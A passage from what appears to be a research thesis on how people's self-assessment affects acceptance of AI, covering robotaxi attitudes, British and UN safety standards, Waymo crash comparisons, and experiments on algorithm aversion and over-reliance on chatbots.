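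Some people want to know who will be responsible for a crash, a concern that a lower crash rate wouldn't resolve. In the Tech Brew poll, 75% wanted more clarity about legal liability. *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* (Ardary, 2026) describes Texans who support self-driving vehicles but want more accountability from the companies that operate them.

Asking people to name a minimum level of safety may make their demands look stricter. In *Changes in Traffic Jams and Injuries Impact on Acceptability of Automated Vehicles*, Egner instead had people rate scenarios in which self-driving trucks replaced human drivers and changed traffic jams and injuries by −100% to +100%. Acceptance shifted most around zero, where the trucks went from more dangerous than human drivers to safer, and a change from 0% to 10% mattered much more than one from 50% to 60%.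 This suggests that people care a good deal about whether a machine is any safer than humans, even if they ask for far more when they have to name a number.

Overall acceptance of self-driving trucks was low. Egner excluded 116 of the 447 respondents because they gave the same answer to every scenario. He also dropped 47 answers that rejected the trucks even when they improved everything. Many of these answers may have been careless, but the exclusions would also remove people who refuse self-driving trucks no matter how safe they are.

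### What people do when robotaxis arrive

Shariff and colleagues surveyed people about imaginary cars and warned that people might behave differently with real ones, which now exist. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating commercially in 13 American metropolitan areas by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier.

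Growth has been uneven. Rides fell by 3% between the second and third quarters, and September's weekly total was only about 8% above April's. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean people had lost interest.

MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) covers a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents conducted between February and May 2026. Only 5% had recently used a driverless ride-hailing service, and most doubted that the cars were safe. A small share of the population can take a lot of rides, so driverless services can provide more than a million rides a month even if most people distrust them.

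The other 95% did not necessarily all refuse. Some may live outside the service area, find the rides too expensive or rarely take taxis. Riders may not know how safe the cars are, and may choose them because they are cheap, quiet or close by. Neither group's behaviour shows the minimum safety they would accept.

Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, although many aren't ready to give up the wheel completely, according to Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026). Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Most Londoners also felt uncomfortable in YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, but they tended to think the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

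Robotaxis mostly compete with other ways of being driven. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. Some passengers may have switched, though other changes in the market could also be responsible. A passenger choosing between Waymo and Uber will not be driving either way, and so does not need to compare the car with their own driving. Even someone who thinks they drive better than almost anyone could prefer the robotaxi. The success of robotaxis is therefore weak evidence of how many people would let a car replace their own driving, which is the choice that overrating oneself should affect most.

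## Which human driver regulators and companies use

A regulator who has to approve a robotaxi must decide which human driver it ought to beat. Britain has chosen a "careful and competent" driver, who is better than average. Waymo mostly publishes comparisons with the average driver in the cities where it operates, but it also tests its software against a simulated driver who is always sober and attentive.

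### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the cars. The human standard for this second aim is the drivers whom the cars replace, who will include careless and drunk ones, so a car could achieve it without being as safe as a careful and competent driver.

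The standard Parliament chose for self-driving cars is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a human is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, also considered using the average driver or a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed beyond that, and the commissions left the choice to ministers.

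In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles for consultation. Most describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. It decided against a numerical target, such as having a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one.

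The tenth principle comes closest to defining which human drivers to use as the standard. Under it, a company that compares its cars with human drivers should use data that represents British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A crash rate for all drivers would need some adjustment to satisfy this principle.

The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the consultation ran until 9 September and that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. The standard is therefore already law in late 2026, but the principles that explain it are still a draft.

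### The driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It forbids them to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A preventable collision is roughly one that a competent and careful human driver would have avoided, so the regulation includes a numerical model of such a driver.

Suppose another car starts to cut in. Once it has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car by about 7.6 metres per second every second. If the other car keeps a steady speed, the gap that the model driver needs to avoid a crash is approximately

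$$d \approx v\left(t + \frac{r}{2}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the cars are closing, $t$ is the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, $r$ is the 0.6 seconds the brakes take to build up, and $a$ is the full braking rate. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the driver needs about 21 metres. If the gap is 23 metres, the crash is preventable and the automated system has to avoid it. If the gap is 15 metres, even the model driver crashes, and the system doesn't have to do better.

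The result depends on the reaction time assumed. Some respondents to an earlier British call for evidence wanted self-driving cars to react faster than the 1.6 seconds that they said courts consider reasonable for a human. Their views are in a summary that shares its title with the later consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). A driver who takes 1.6 seconds to start braking needs about 25.5 metres, so the crash with a 23-metre gap would no longer be preventable. The two reaction times may be measured from slightly different moments, but both are meant to describe a reasonable driver.

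A 2022 amendment added a second model, of a driver who eases off early when a gap starts to look unsafe. This driver can avoid some crashes that the driver in the first model can't. Neither model was designed for robotaxis in cities. A broader UN regulation for automated driving also uses a competent and careful human as its standard. The British government expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

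### Crashes per mile

The simplest way to compare a robotaxi with human drivers is to count crashes. American companies must report their robotaxis' crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Waymo divides its crashes by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. It calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways.

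Waymo measures the human crash rate by counting crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, once for each driver. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi with the crash figure would make it look much worse than it is.

Waymo adjusts the human benchmark by giving more weight to crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. It also adds injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. The regulator estimates that these make up 32% of all injury crashes, so the benchmark includes 100 injury crashes for every 68 in police records.

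By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals, calculated from those counts, allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the human benchmark.

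| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are. It also can't adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

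### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher.

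The Austin result is based on too little driving to mean much. Collision Repair Mag reports that it comes from about 555,000 miles, in which average human drivers would have had about two crashes. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, but Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain it. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, but that is a different measure.

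Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that empty cars skew comparisons of injuries. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% of human crashes, but about half of the driverless cars were empty. When the driverless car had passengers, 44% of crashes injured somebody, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo's injury figures probably have the same weakness. An empty car on its way to a pick-up spares a human driver from injury, but that isn't evidence that it drives well. The IIHS crash rate is less affected because it also counts crashes in which nobody is hurt.

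Robotaxi companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to study rear-end crashes. In the more serious ones, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle from behind. For human drivers, the two kinds of crash are equally common.

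There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than average drivers, at least where they have driven most. It doesn't show how often they would crash elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

In its headline, Streetsblog USA makes a different complaint, that the average human driver is far too low a bar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also tried a slightly higher bar, people driving the latest cars with modern safety features. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for this group. But people driving new cars can still be drunk or distracted, and the analysis was a collaboration between Waymo and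 the reinsurer Swiss Re.

### The driver who never looks away

Waymo's simulated driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It is sober, alert and already looking at the danger, but has human reflexes.

Waymo's researchers start with a dangerous situation, such as a reconstructed fatal crash, and put the simulated driver, NIEON, in place of one of the people involved. Unlike the first UN model, NIEON has a reaction time that varies. It starts when another road user does something an attentive driver wouldn't expect, and it is longer if the danger builds up gradually. The researchers based these times on how people reacted in real crashes and near misses. NIEON then brakes or swerves as a person would, and the simulation shows whether the vehicles collide and how hard. Finally, the researchers run Waymo's software through the same situation.

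In a test that Waymo published in 2022, the attentive driver (NIEON) avoided 62.5% of the fatal crashes and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% of the crashes and reduced the risk by 93%. NIEON is a much more realistic standard than an ideal person who never crashes, because it still had more than a third of the crashes.

Waymo designed both the simulated driver and the software it was compared with, and the test covered a small set of crashes. Such a test also starts when danger is already close, so it captures little of the benefit of slowing down half a minute earlier.

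Waymo says it can't easily turn NIEON into a crash rate to compare with its own, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. The same missing data makes it hard to check the British standard against crash records.

### One car, two results

Smart Cities Dive reports that in the IIHS study, human drivers had 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles and Waymo had 1.28. Suppose, using invented figures, that people are drunk, tired or distracted for 10% of the miles they drive, and that half of all human crashes happen in those miles. Attentive drivers would then have the other half of the crashes in 90% of the miles, a rate of 4.06 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.26 crashes per million miles.

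Now imagine a less capable self-driving car that has 3 crashes per million miles.

| Human comparator | Human crashes per million miles | Imaginary car (3.00) | Waymo (1.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 4.06 | 26% fewer, passes | 68% fewer, passes |
| Attentive drivers only | 2.26 | 33% more, fails | 43% fewer, passes |

The imaginary car is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than an attentive one. Over 100 million miles, it would prevent 106 crashes if it replaced a representative mix of drivers, but cause 74 more if it replaced only attentive ones. An attentive driver is therefore right to refuse this car, and attentive drivers could easily be the majority.

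The result depends on the invented shares. If drunk, tired and distracted driving caused only 20% of crashes, the attentive drivers' rate would be 3.61 and the imaginary car would pass both tests. Waymo would fail the test against attentive drivers only if the 10% of miles driven drunk, tired or distracted accounted for more than about 72% of crashes.

### Is the higher standard self-flattery?

*Self-driving vehicles* (2024), the Department for Transport's response to a 2022 consultation, gives the British government's stated reasons for setting the standard above the average driver, none of which concern how well people think they drive. The average includes drivers who are tired, distracted, drunk or on drugs. Human drivers are already legally required to do better than that, so it would be odd to approve a machine that only matched them. The government also thought that the public wouldn't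 accept a lower standard, and that a higher one could delay cars that would make the roads safer.

Of the 66 responses the department could classify, 56% supported the standard and 39% opposed it, but none of the opponents thought it was too strict. In the 2025 call for evidence, people who wanted a higher standard argued that using this one means accepting the current number of road deaths. They also argued that machines have abilities humans lack, and that the public judges machines more harshly.

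Neither record contains evidence that self-image influenced the choice of standard. The department doesn't give drivers' opinions of themselves as a reason, and its summaries of the arguments about the standard don't mention anyone asking for safer cars because they drive well. This is only weak evidence that self-image had no influence. Organisations, which have no driving of their own to judge, sent 65 of the 80 responses in 2025. Individuals who were influenced by their self-image might not notice it, let alone write it down.

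The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes the views of 84 ordinary people who took part in six workshops. One driver said that people "drive differently but all believe they are competent". Most of the drivers thought that most British drivers are careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did.

This could raise the standard indirectly, because someone who thinks the average driver is already careful and competent will take the official standard to mean only average and ask for a higher one. Participants became more willing to accept the standard once the organisers explained that it was well above average. The share who called it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards.

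But some of the strictest demands came from people who don't drive. Among the non-drivers in rural Norfolk, one wanted the standard to be "excellent" and another didn't think it should be based on humans at all. They can't have been comparing the cars with an inflated view of their own driving. Some drivers were just as demanding, including one who wanted "exceptionally" added to "careful and competent", so both groups may simply have wanted fewer deaths.

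The workshops also suggest that people imagine a better human driver than the official models describe. Participants who were shown examples of road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, but the UN's model driver and NIEON both crash when they have too little time to react.

People may also underestimate how dangerous human driving is. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 92% of survey respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. Few people know such statistics, so the error may come more from ignorance than from a flattering view of human drivers, but either way it would make human drivers look safer than they are. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway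 safety offices, complains in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the safety record of human drivers.

Drivers' self-image could still affect the official standard through public opinion. The Law Commissions concluded that an acceptable level of safety depends on what risks the public will accept, and ministers want a standard the public will trust. If drivers demanded safer cars because they overrated themselves, officials might raise the standard even if no one mentioned self-image in a consultation. But when Shariff and colleagues lowered people's opinion of their own driving, they detected no fall in the safety people wanted from self-driving cars.

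## When confidence in one's own judgment leads people to reject AI advice

Most people in the driving surveys had never ridden in the cars they were asked about. Experiments on advice are closer to a real choice. People make an estimate, see one from an algorithm or another person, and can then change their answer, often with money at stake. Researchers can score both the person and the adviser, so they can tell whether someone was right to ignore the advice.

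### How researchers measure advice-taking

In an experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw another estimate, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. The usual measure of how far people move is the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

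Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and changes their guess to 152 has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, so their weight on advice is 0.45. The scale runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. If the adviser is one randomly chosen person, people should generally move halfway, because the errors in two guesses partly cancel out. In practice they tend to move only 30% to 35% of the way.

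Overconfidence probably explains some of people's tendency to favor their own judgment over AI advice. But people also know the reasons for their own guess and not the adviser's, so they may trust their guess more without being vain. A low score on a measure of advice-taking could mean either that someone thinks highly of themselves or that they think little of the adviser.

Logg and colleagues showed everyone the same number and changed only its label. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and people who thought it came from other participants gave it 0.30. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether two strangers would find each other attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 academics who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected, on average, that people would prefer the human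 advice.

The advice of 163 pounds was actually the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the man weighed 164. People should have given advice that accurate more than half the weight in their final estimates, so they trusted themselves too much whether they were told it came from an algorithm or from other people. They discounted it less when they thought it came from an algorithm.

### Replacing oneself or somebody else

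In another experiment, Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Half chose between an algorithm and another participant, and half between the same algorithm and themselves. The preference for the algorithm was weaker among people who could choose themselves.

This contrast bears more directly on self-enhancement than a simple refusal to use an algorithm, because the algorithm, the task and the pay are the same in both choices. In the acceptance rule, a person's extra margin for machines, $m$, raises the bar for the algorithm equally whether it would replace them or somebody else. The difference between the two bars is therefore

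$$(\hat{P}_{\text{self}} + c + m) - (\hat{P}_{\text{other}} + m) = (\hat{P}_{\text{self}} - \hat{P}_{\text{other}}) + c$$

The first part is how much better people think they are than the other person, and $c$ is the control premium. Distrust of machines drops out, as does any overestimation that people extend equally to themselves and others. Control remains, and there is good reason to think it matters, because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people became much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could adjust its forecasts slightly. On a hard task, where people tend to rank themselves below others, control might even explain the whole difference.

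### Losing faith in an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on rejecting algorithms. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Before making ten paid forecasts, they chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would count. Some had first seen 15 of the model's predictions and how each turned out.

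People who had seen the model make forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better than the human, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. In a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, the human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made people less likely to bet on it.

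People seem to have rejected the model because seeing it perform lowered their confidence in it, not because they thought too highly of their own forecasts. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.0 to 3.2 among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7 in every group. Dietvorst and colleagues found that lower confidence in the model explained the change in people's choices, while confidence in the human did not. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and a stranger, where their opinion of themselves was irrelevant.

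Logg and colleagues point out that people who had not seen the model perform mostly chose it over their own judgment. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. People often prefer an algorithm at first, then judge its mistakes more harshly than a human's.

Self-confidence does seem to play a role in other results from the same paper. People were more likely to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, though this compares two separate experiments. In another study, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly varied how accurate a forecast had to be to earn money. When it only had to be within 20 percentiles of the right answer, people were more confident in their own forecasts than under stricter payment rules (3.20 against 2.67), but about equally confident in the model. They were also less likely to choose the model, and their higher self-confidence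 statistically explained this.

Only 69 people had the easy target, and they rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. Still, this is evidence that raising people's confidence in themselves makes them less willing to use an algorithm, whatever they think of the algorithm. It also fits the finding that people rate themselves more favourably on easy tasks.

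### People who overestimate their scores

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) examined whether people who overrate themselves reject good advice. The 249 participants worked on difficult multiple-choice logic questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The AI answered four of every six questions correctly. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

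| Self-assessment | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Overestimated their score | 32% | 45% |

The overestimators would have done better, scoring 67%, if they had copied the AI every time. They rejected its good advice as well as its bad advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched much less often than the people who had judged themselves accurately.

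Participants estimated their score after receiving the AI's help, so ignoring the AI could have made them overestimators. Two people might each be able to get two of the six questions right alone, and both believe at the end that they got four. If one took the AI's advice and got four, while the other ignored it and got two, only the second would count as overestimating, even though they were equally confident and differed only in how much they relied on the AI. Asking for the estimate before giving the advice would have avoided this problem.

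He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-assessments. Half of the participants did four practice questions that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 who had misjudged their first score, the average misjudgment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the overestimators switched to the AI's answer only slightly more often than before (36%, up from 31%), a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which wasn't statistically significant either.

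The people who had underestimated themselves got worse after the practice, falling from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that learning how good they were, and seeing the AI make mistakes, made them feel superior to it. A simpler explanation is regression toward the mean. People who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, and they are unlikely to be as lucky on the next six questions. The same effect would make the overestimators look better the second time. Across all participants, those who had the practice did no better on the second set of questions than those who didn't, and relied on the AI no differently. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether correcting people's self-image would make them use AI better.

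The lie-detection study described earlier has a similar problem with timing. It also found only a modest correlation, 0.34, between people's belief that they were better than the AI and how far they departed from its scores. Squaring the correlation shows that, even if this belief was a cause, it accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how far people departed.

Those departures substantially reduced accuracy. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a true account is rated more truthful than a false one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The better AI scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts.

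But overconfidence can't easily explain which verdicts people changed. They moved the AI's scores by an average of 19 points out of 100 towards "true" when it had called an account a lie, but by only 5 points towards "lie" when it had called an account true. Someone who simply thinks they are the better judge should overrule both kinds of verdict. Loconte and colleagues think that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences, and that people generally presume others are honest.

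### Making experts less sure of themselves

The most convincing evidence that overconfidence leads people to reject AI comes from two experiments that reduced overconfidence. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict apartment listing prices. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price, and the ten best performers won €50. For each apartment, the agents could make the prediction themselves or hand it to an AI, without knowing what the AI would predict.

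Half of the agents, chosen at random, first saw graphs of how the AI used each feature of an apartment, such as its size or year of construction. None of the agents learned how accurate the AI was, or how accurate they were themselves.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected own accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Real own accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Expected accuracy of the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% |
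| Predictions handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average final error | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The agents became less confident in themselves and handed over more of the work, though their own accuracy and their opinion of the AI didn't change significantly. They seem to have noticed that the AI gave weight to things they had overlooked, and concluded that their own method was worse than they had thought.

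A second experiment had a similar result. It asked 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. The explanation cut their average overconfidence from 11.8 percentage points to 4.2 and raised the share of predictions they handed over from 53.5% to 59.1%. Their confidence fell more for loans that people usually misjudge than for loans they usually judge correctly, so the explanation did more than make them less confident in general.

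This contrasts with the experiment by Shariff and colleagues, in which a warning about overconfidence lowered people's opinion of their own driving but not the level of safety they demanded of self-driving cars. Perhaps people can easily accept a general warning without acting on it. The estate agents also had a specific job that either they or the AI would do, whereas the drivers were imagining a ride in somebody else's car.

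Even so, von Zahn and colleagues randomised the explanations, not people's confidence. Seeing how an AI works might make people more comfortable with it without changing how accurate they think it is. The researchers estimated that better self-assessment accounted for only about 23% of the estate agents' extra delegation, but nearly all of it in the loan experiment.

The agents' expectations also suggest that something other than overconfidence kept them from delegating to the AI. Without the explanation, they expected the AI to be right about ten percentage points more often than they would be, on average, but they still made 59% of the predictions themselves. Some may have kept only the apartments they felt sure about, and others may have wanted to do their own job. Von Zahn and colleagues think people mostly ask whether they are good enough to do a task, not whether the AI would do it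 better. If so, an overconfident person could turn down an AI that they consider superior. Even with the explanation, the agents' average error was well above the €113,524 it would have been if they had left every prediction to the AI.

### When people rely on AI too much

Most of these experiments tested algorithms built for a narrow task, with a track record that researchers could check. With chatbots, people often make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too much. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, and let them use a chatbot if they wanted. They used it for 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33%. For easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

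The gap doesn't show that any individual misjudged their own habits, because these were different people. Stating a preference is also not quite the same as predicting what one will do. But most of this AI use had little benefit. In another of the experiments, people expected AI to save them 56 seconds a task and it saved about 8, a difference that could be chance. On the easy versions, AI made them 10 seconds slower, partly because they had to write the prompt.

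People here overestimated the AI rather than themselves. They predicted accurately how long they would take alone (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but thought they would need only half as long with AI as they actually did. They also expected the tasks to be more mentally demanding without help than they were, so if anything they underestimated themselves. Experience didn't correct this within a session. People whom Yu and colleagues had assigned to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who started without it.

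Chatbots can also lead people to overestimate how well they have done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems from a law school admission test. In the first, using a chatbot raised their scores by about three points, but they overestimated their performance by about four. The pattern Kruger and Dunning had described, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, no longer appeared.

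Koch argues that people judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce, even when much of it came from the AI. Fernandes's figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, because people also overestimate their scores without AI. Work done with AI can be a poor measure of a person's own ability. In a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues that Koch also covers, students with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice sessions, then 17% worse than other students when they had to work without it.

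An AI that expresses confidence may make people more confident in their own judgment. In an experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was no longer involved.

### How overconfidence can lead to either mistake

Overrating themselves should make people rely on AI less, because the AI has to seem more accurate before they will follow it. Yet they can still rely on it too much. The table shows three hypothetical people, each of whom is right 70% of the time but thinks they are right 80% of the time. None of them cares about control or requires a machine to outperform them by an extra margin.

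| Person | Believed accuracy with AI | Real accuracy with AI | Choice | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fairly accurate view of the AI | 78% | 75% | Own judgment | 5 points |
| Is impressed by a fluent chatbot | 90% | 65% | AI | 5 points |
| Expects to catch the chatbot's mistakes | 84% | 64% | AI | 6 points |

The thesis describes the person with a fairly accurate view of the AI, who would have accepted its help if they had also judged themselves correctly. The person impressed by the chatbot overrates themselves just as much but overrates the chatbot even more. Self-enhancement didn't cause their mistake of following its advice, and an even higher opinion of themselves would have prevented it.

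The person who expects to catch the chatbot's mistakes knows that it is right only 60% of the time. They believe they will spot and fix 60% of its errors, which would raise accuracy to 84%, but they actually fix 10% and end up at 64%. Here overconfidence does cause automation bias, because the person overrates their ability to check the chatbot's answers.

So it matters which skill people overrate, because confidence in producing an answer makes them less likely to use AI, while confidence in checking one makes them more likely to. The order probably matters too. In the study by He and colleagues, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which gave them something to defend. Someone who opens a chatbot first may never form their own answer.

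None of these experiments measured how well people thought they could check an AI's work, so overconfident checking is only a plausible cause of over-reliance. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers that points the other way. Those who were more confident in their own abilities reported scrutinising AI output more, while those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. These are self-reports, though, and people may overstate how carefully they work.

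### Other reasons for rejecting good advice

Many people turn down a better algorithm even when their own ability is not involved. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, had 143 German students imagine running a business that could use either an algorithm or human experts to provide its service. The algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. A card drawn from a pack decided the outcome, with seven winning cards out of ten for the algorithm and six for the experts, so the students could see that these odds were real. They earned €4 if the service succeeded.

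Overall, 39% of the students chose the experts. The share was 49% when the service was driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, and 29% when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. Neither overconfidence nor a wish to decide for oneself can explain this, since the students weren't competing with the algorithm and somebody else would do the work either way. They also knew the odds, so they weren't underestimating the algorithm unless they didn't believe the numbers. The remaining explanation is something like the extra margin for machines, which grew with the seriousness of the task. But the choice cost them only 40 cents on average, and some may have answered as they would in a real hospital or court, where a stated success rate isn't the only thing that matters.

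People may also think an algorithm can't deal with their particular case. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge, who found in 2019 that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions. Longoni and colleagues attributed this to patients' belief that their case is unique and that a machine won't account for what makes it so. A patient can believe this without overrating themselves or their doctor. They might be right if they have a rare condition that the algorithm's data doesn't cover, though most patients can't be exceptions.

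This belief makes it harder to interpret differences between what people accept for themselves and what they accept for others. A patient who thinks only their own case is unusual will accept an algorithm for other people and refuse it for themselves, just as an overconfident driver would. The belief is very unlikely to have affected the estimates of airline passengers in Logg's experiment, but it could matter whenever the decision is about the person making it. A study that finds people more willing to let AI replace others than themselves should therefore also measure how good they think they are, and preferably change that opinion, as the explanations did for the estate agents.

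Professionals have a further reason to be wary, because other people judge how they reach their decisions. Victoria Shaffer and colleagues found in 2013 that people prefer doctors who don't consult an algorithm, and that they judge professionals more harshly for taking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A doctor could have an accurate view of their own skill, know that the algorithm is better, and still ignore it to keep their patients' respect. Officials who override algorithms may have similar motives. Showing people with this motive how often they are wrong would do little to change their behaviour, because they already know.

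## How human baselines in AI tests are set

The experiments on advice scored people and algorithms on the same task. Outside the laboratory, people who judge an AI system mostly rely on published comparisons, where researchers have decided what counts as human performance. Researchers can set that standard too high if they overestimate how well people think, or too low if they test people who don't care about the result or can't use their normal tools.

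### Measuring networks against an idealised human

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) argues that critics of deep learning set the human standard too high. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, trains networks with many layers of simple processing units. Critics said that these networks need too much data, misclassify trick images, can't be understood and exploit loopholes instead of solving problems. Buckner replied that people have much the same faults. He thinks critics overlook this because of anthropofabulation, the inflated picture of human competence that also appeared in the lie-detection study. He traces anthropofabulation to introspection and culture.

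Critics say neural networks need too much data, because they learned to label pictures from a database of 14 million images, while a child seems to learn what a new toy is from a single encounter. Buckner objects to counting that encounter as one example. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provide 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. He also counts the brain's replay of memories during sleep, which brings the total to tens of thousands of examples. The gap is harder to explain this way in Go. The program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, and Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, can't have played more than 50,000. Each of Lee's games would have to count as at least 2,000 for the two to have had equal practice.

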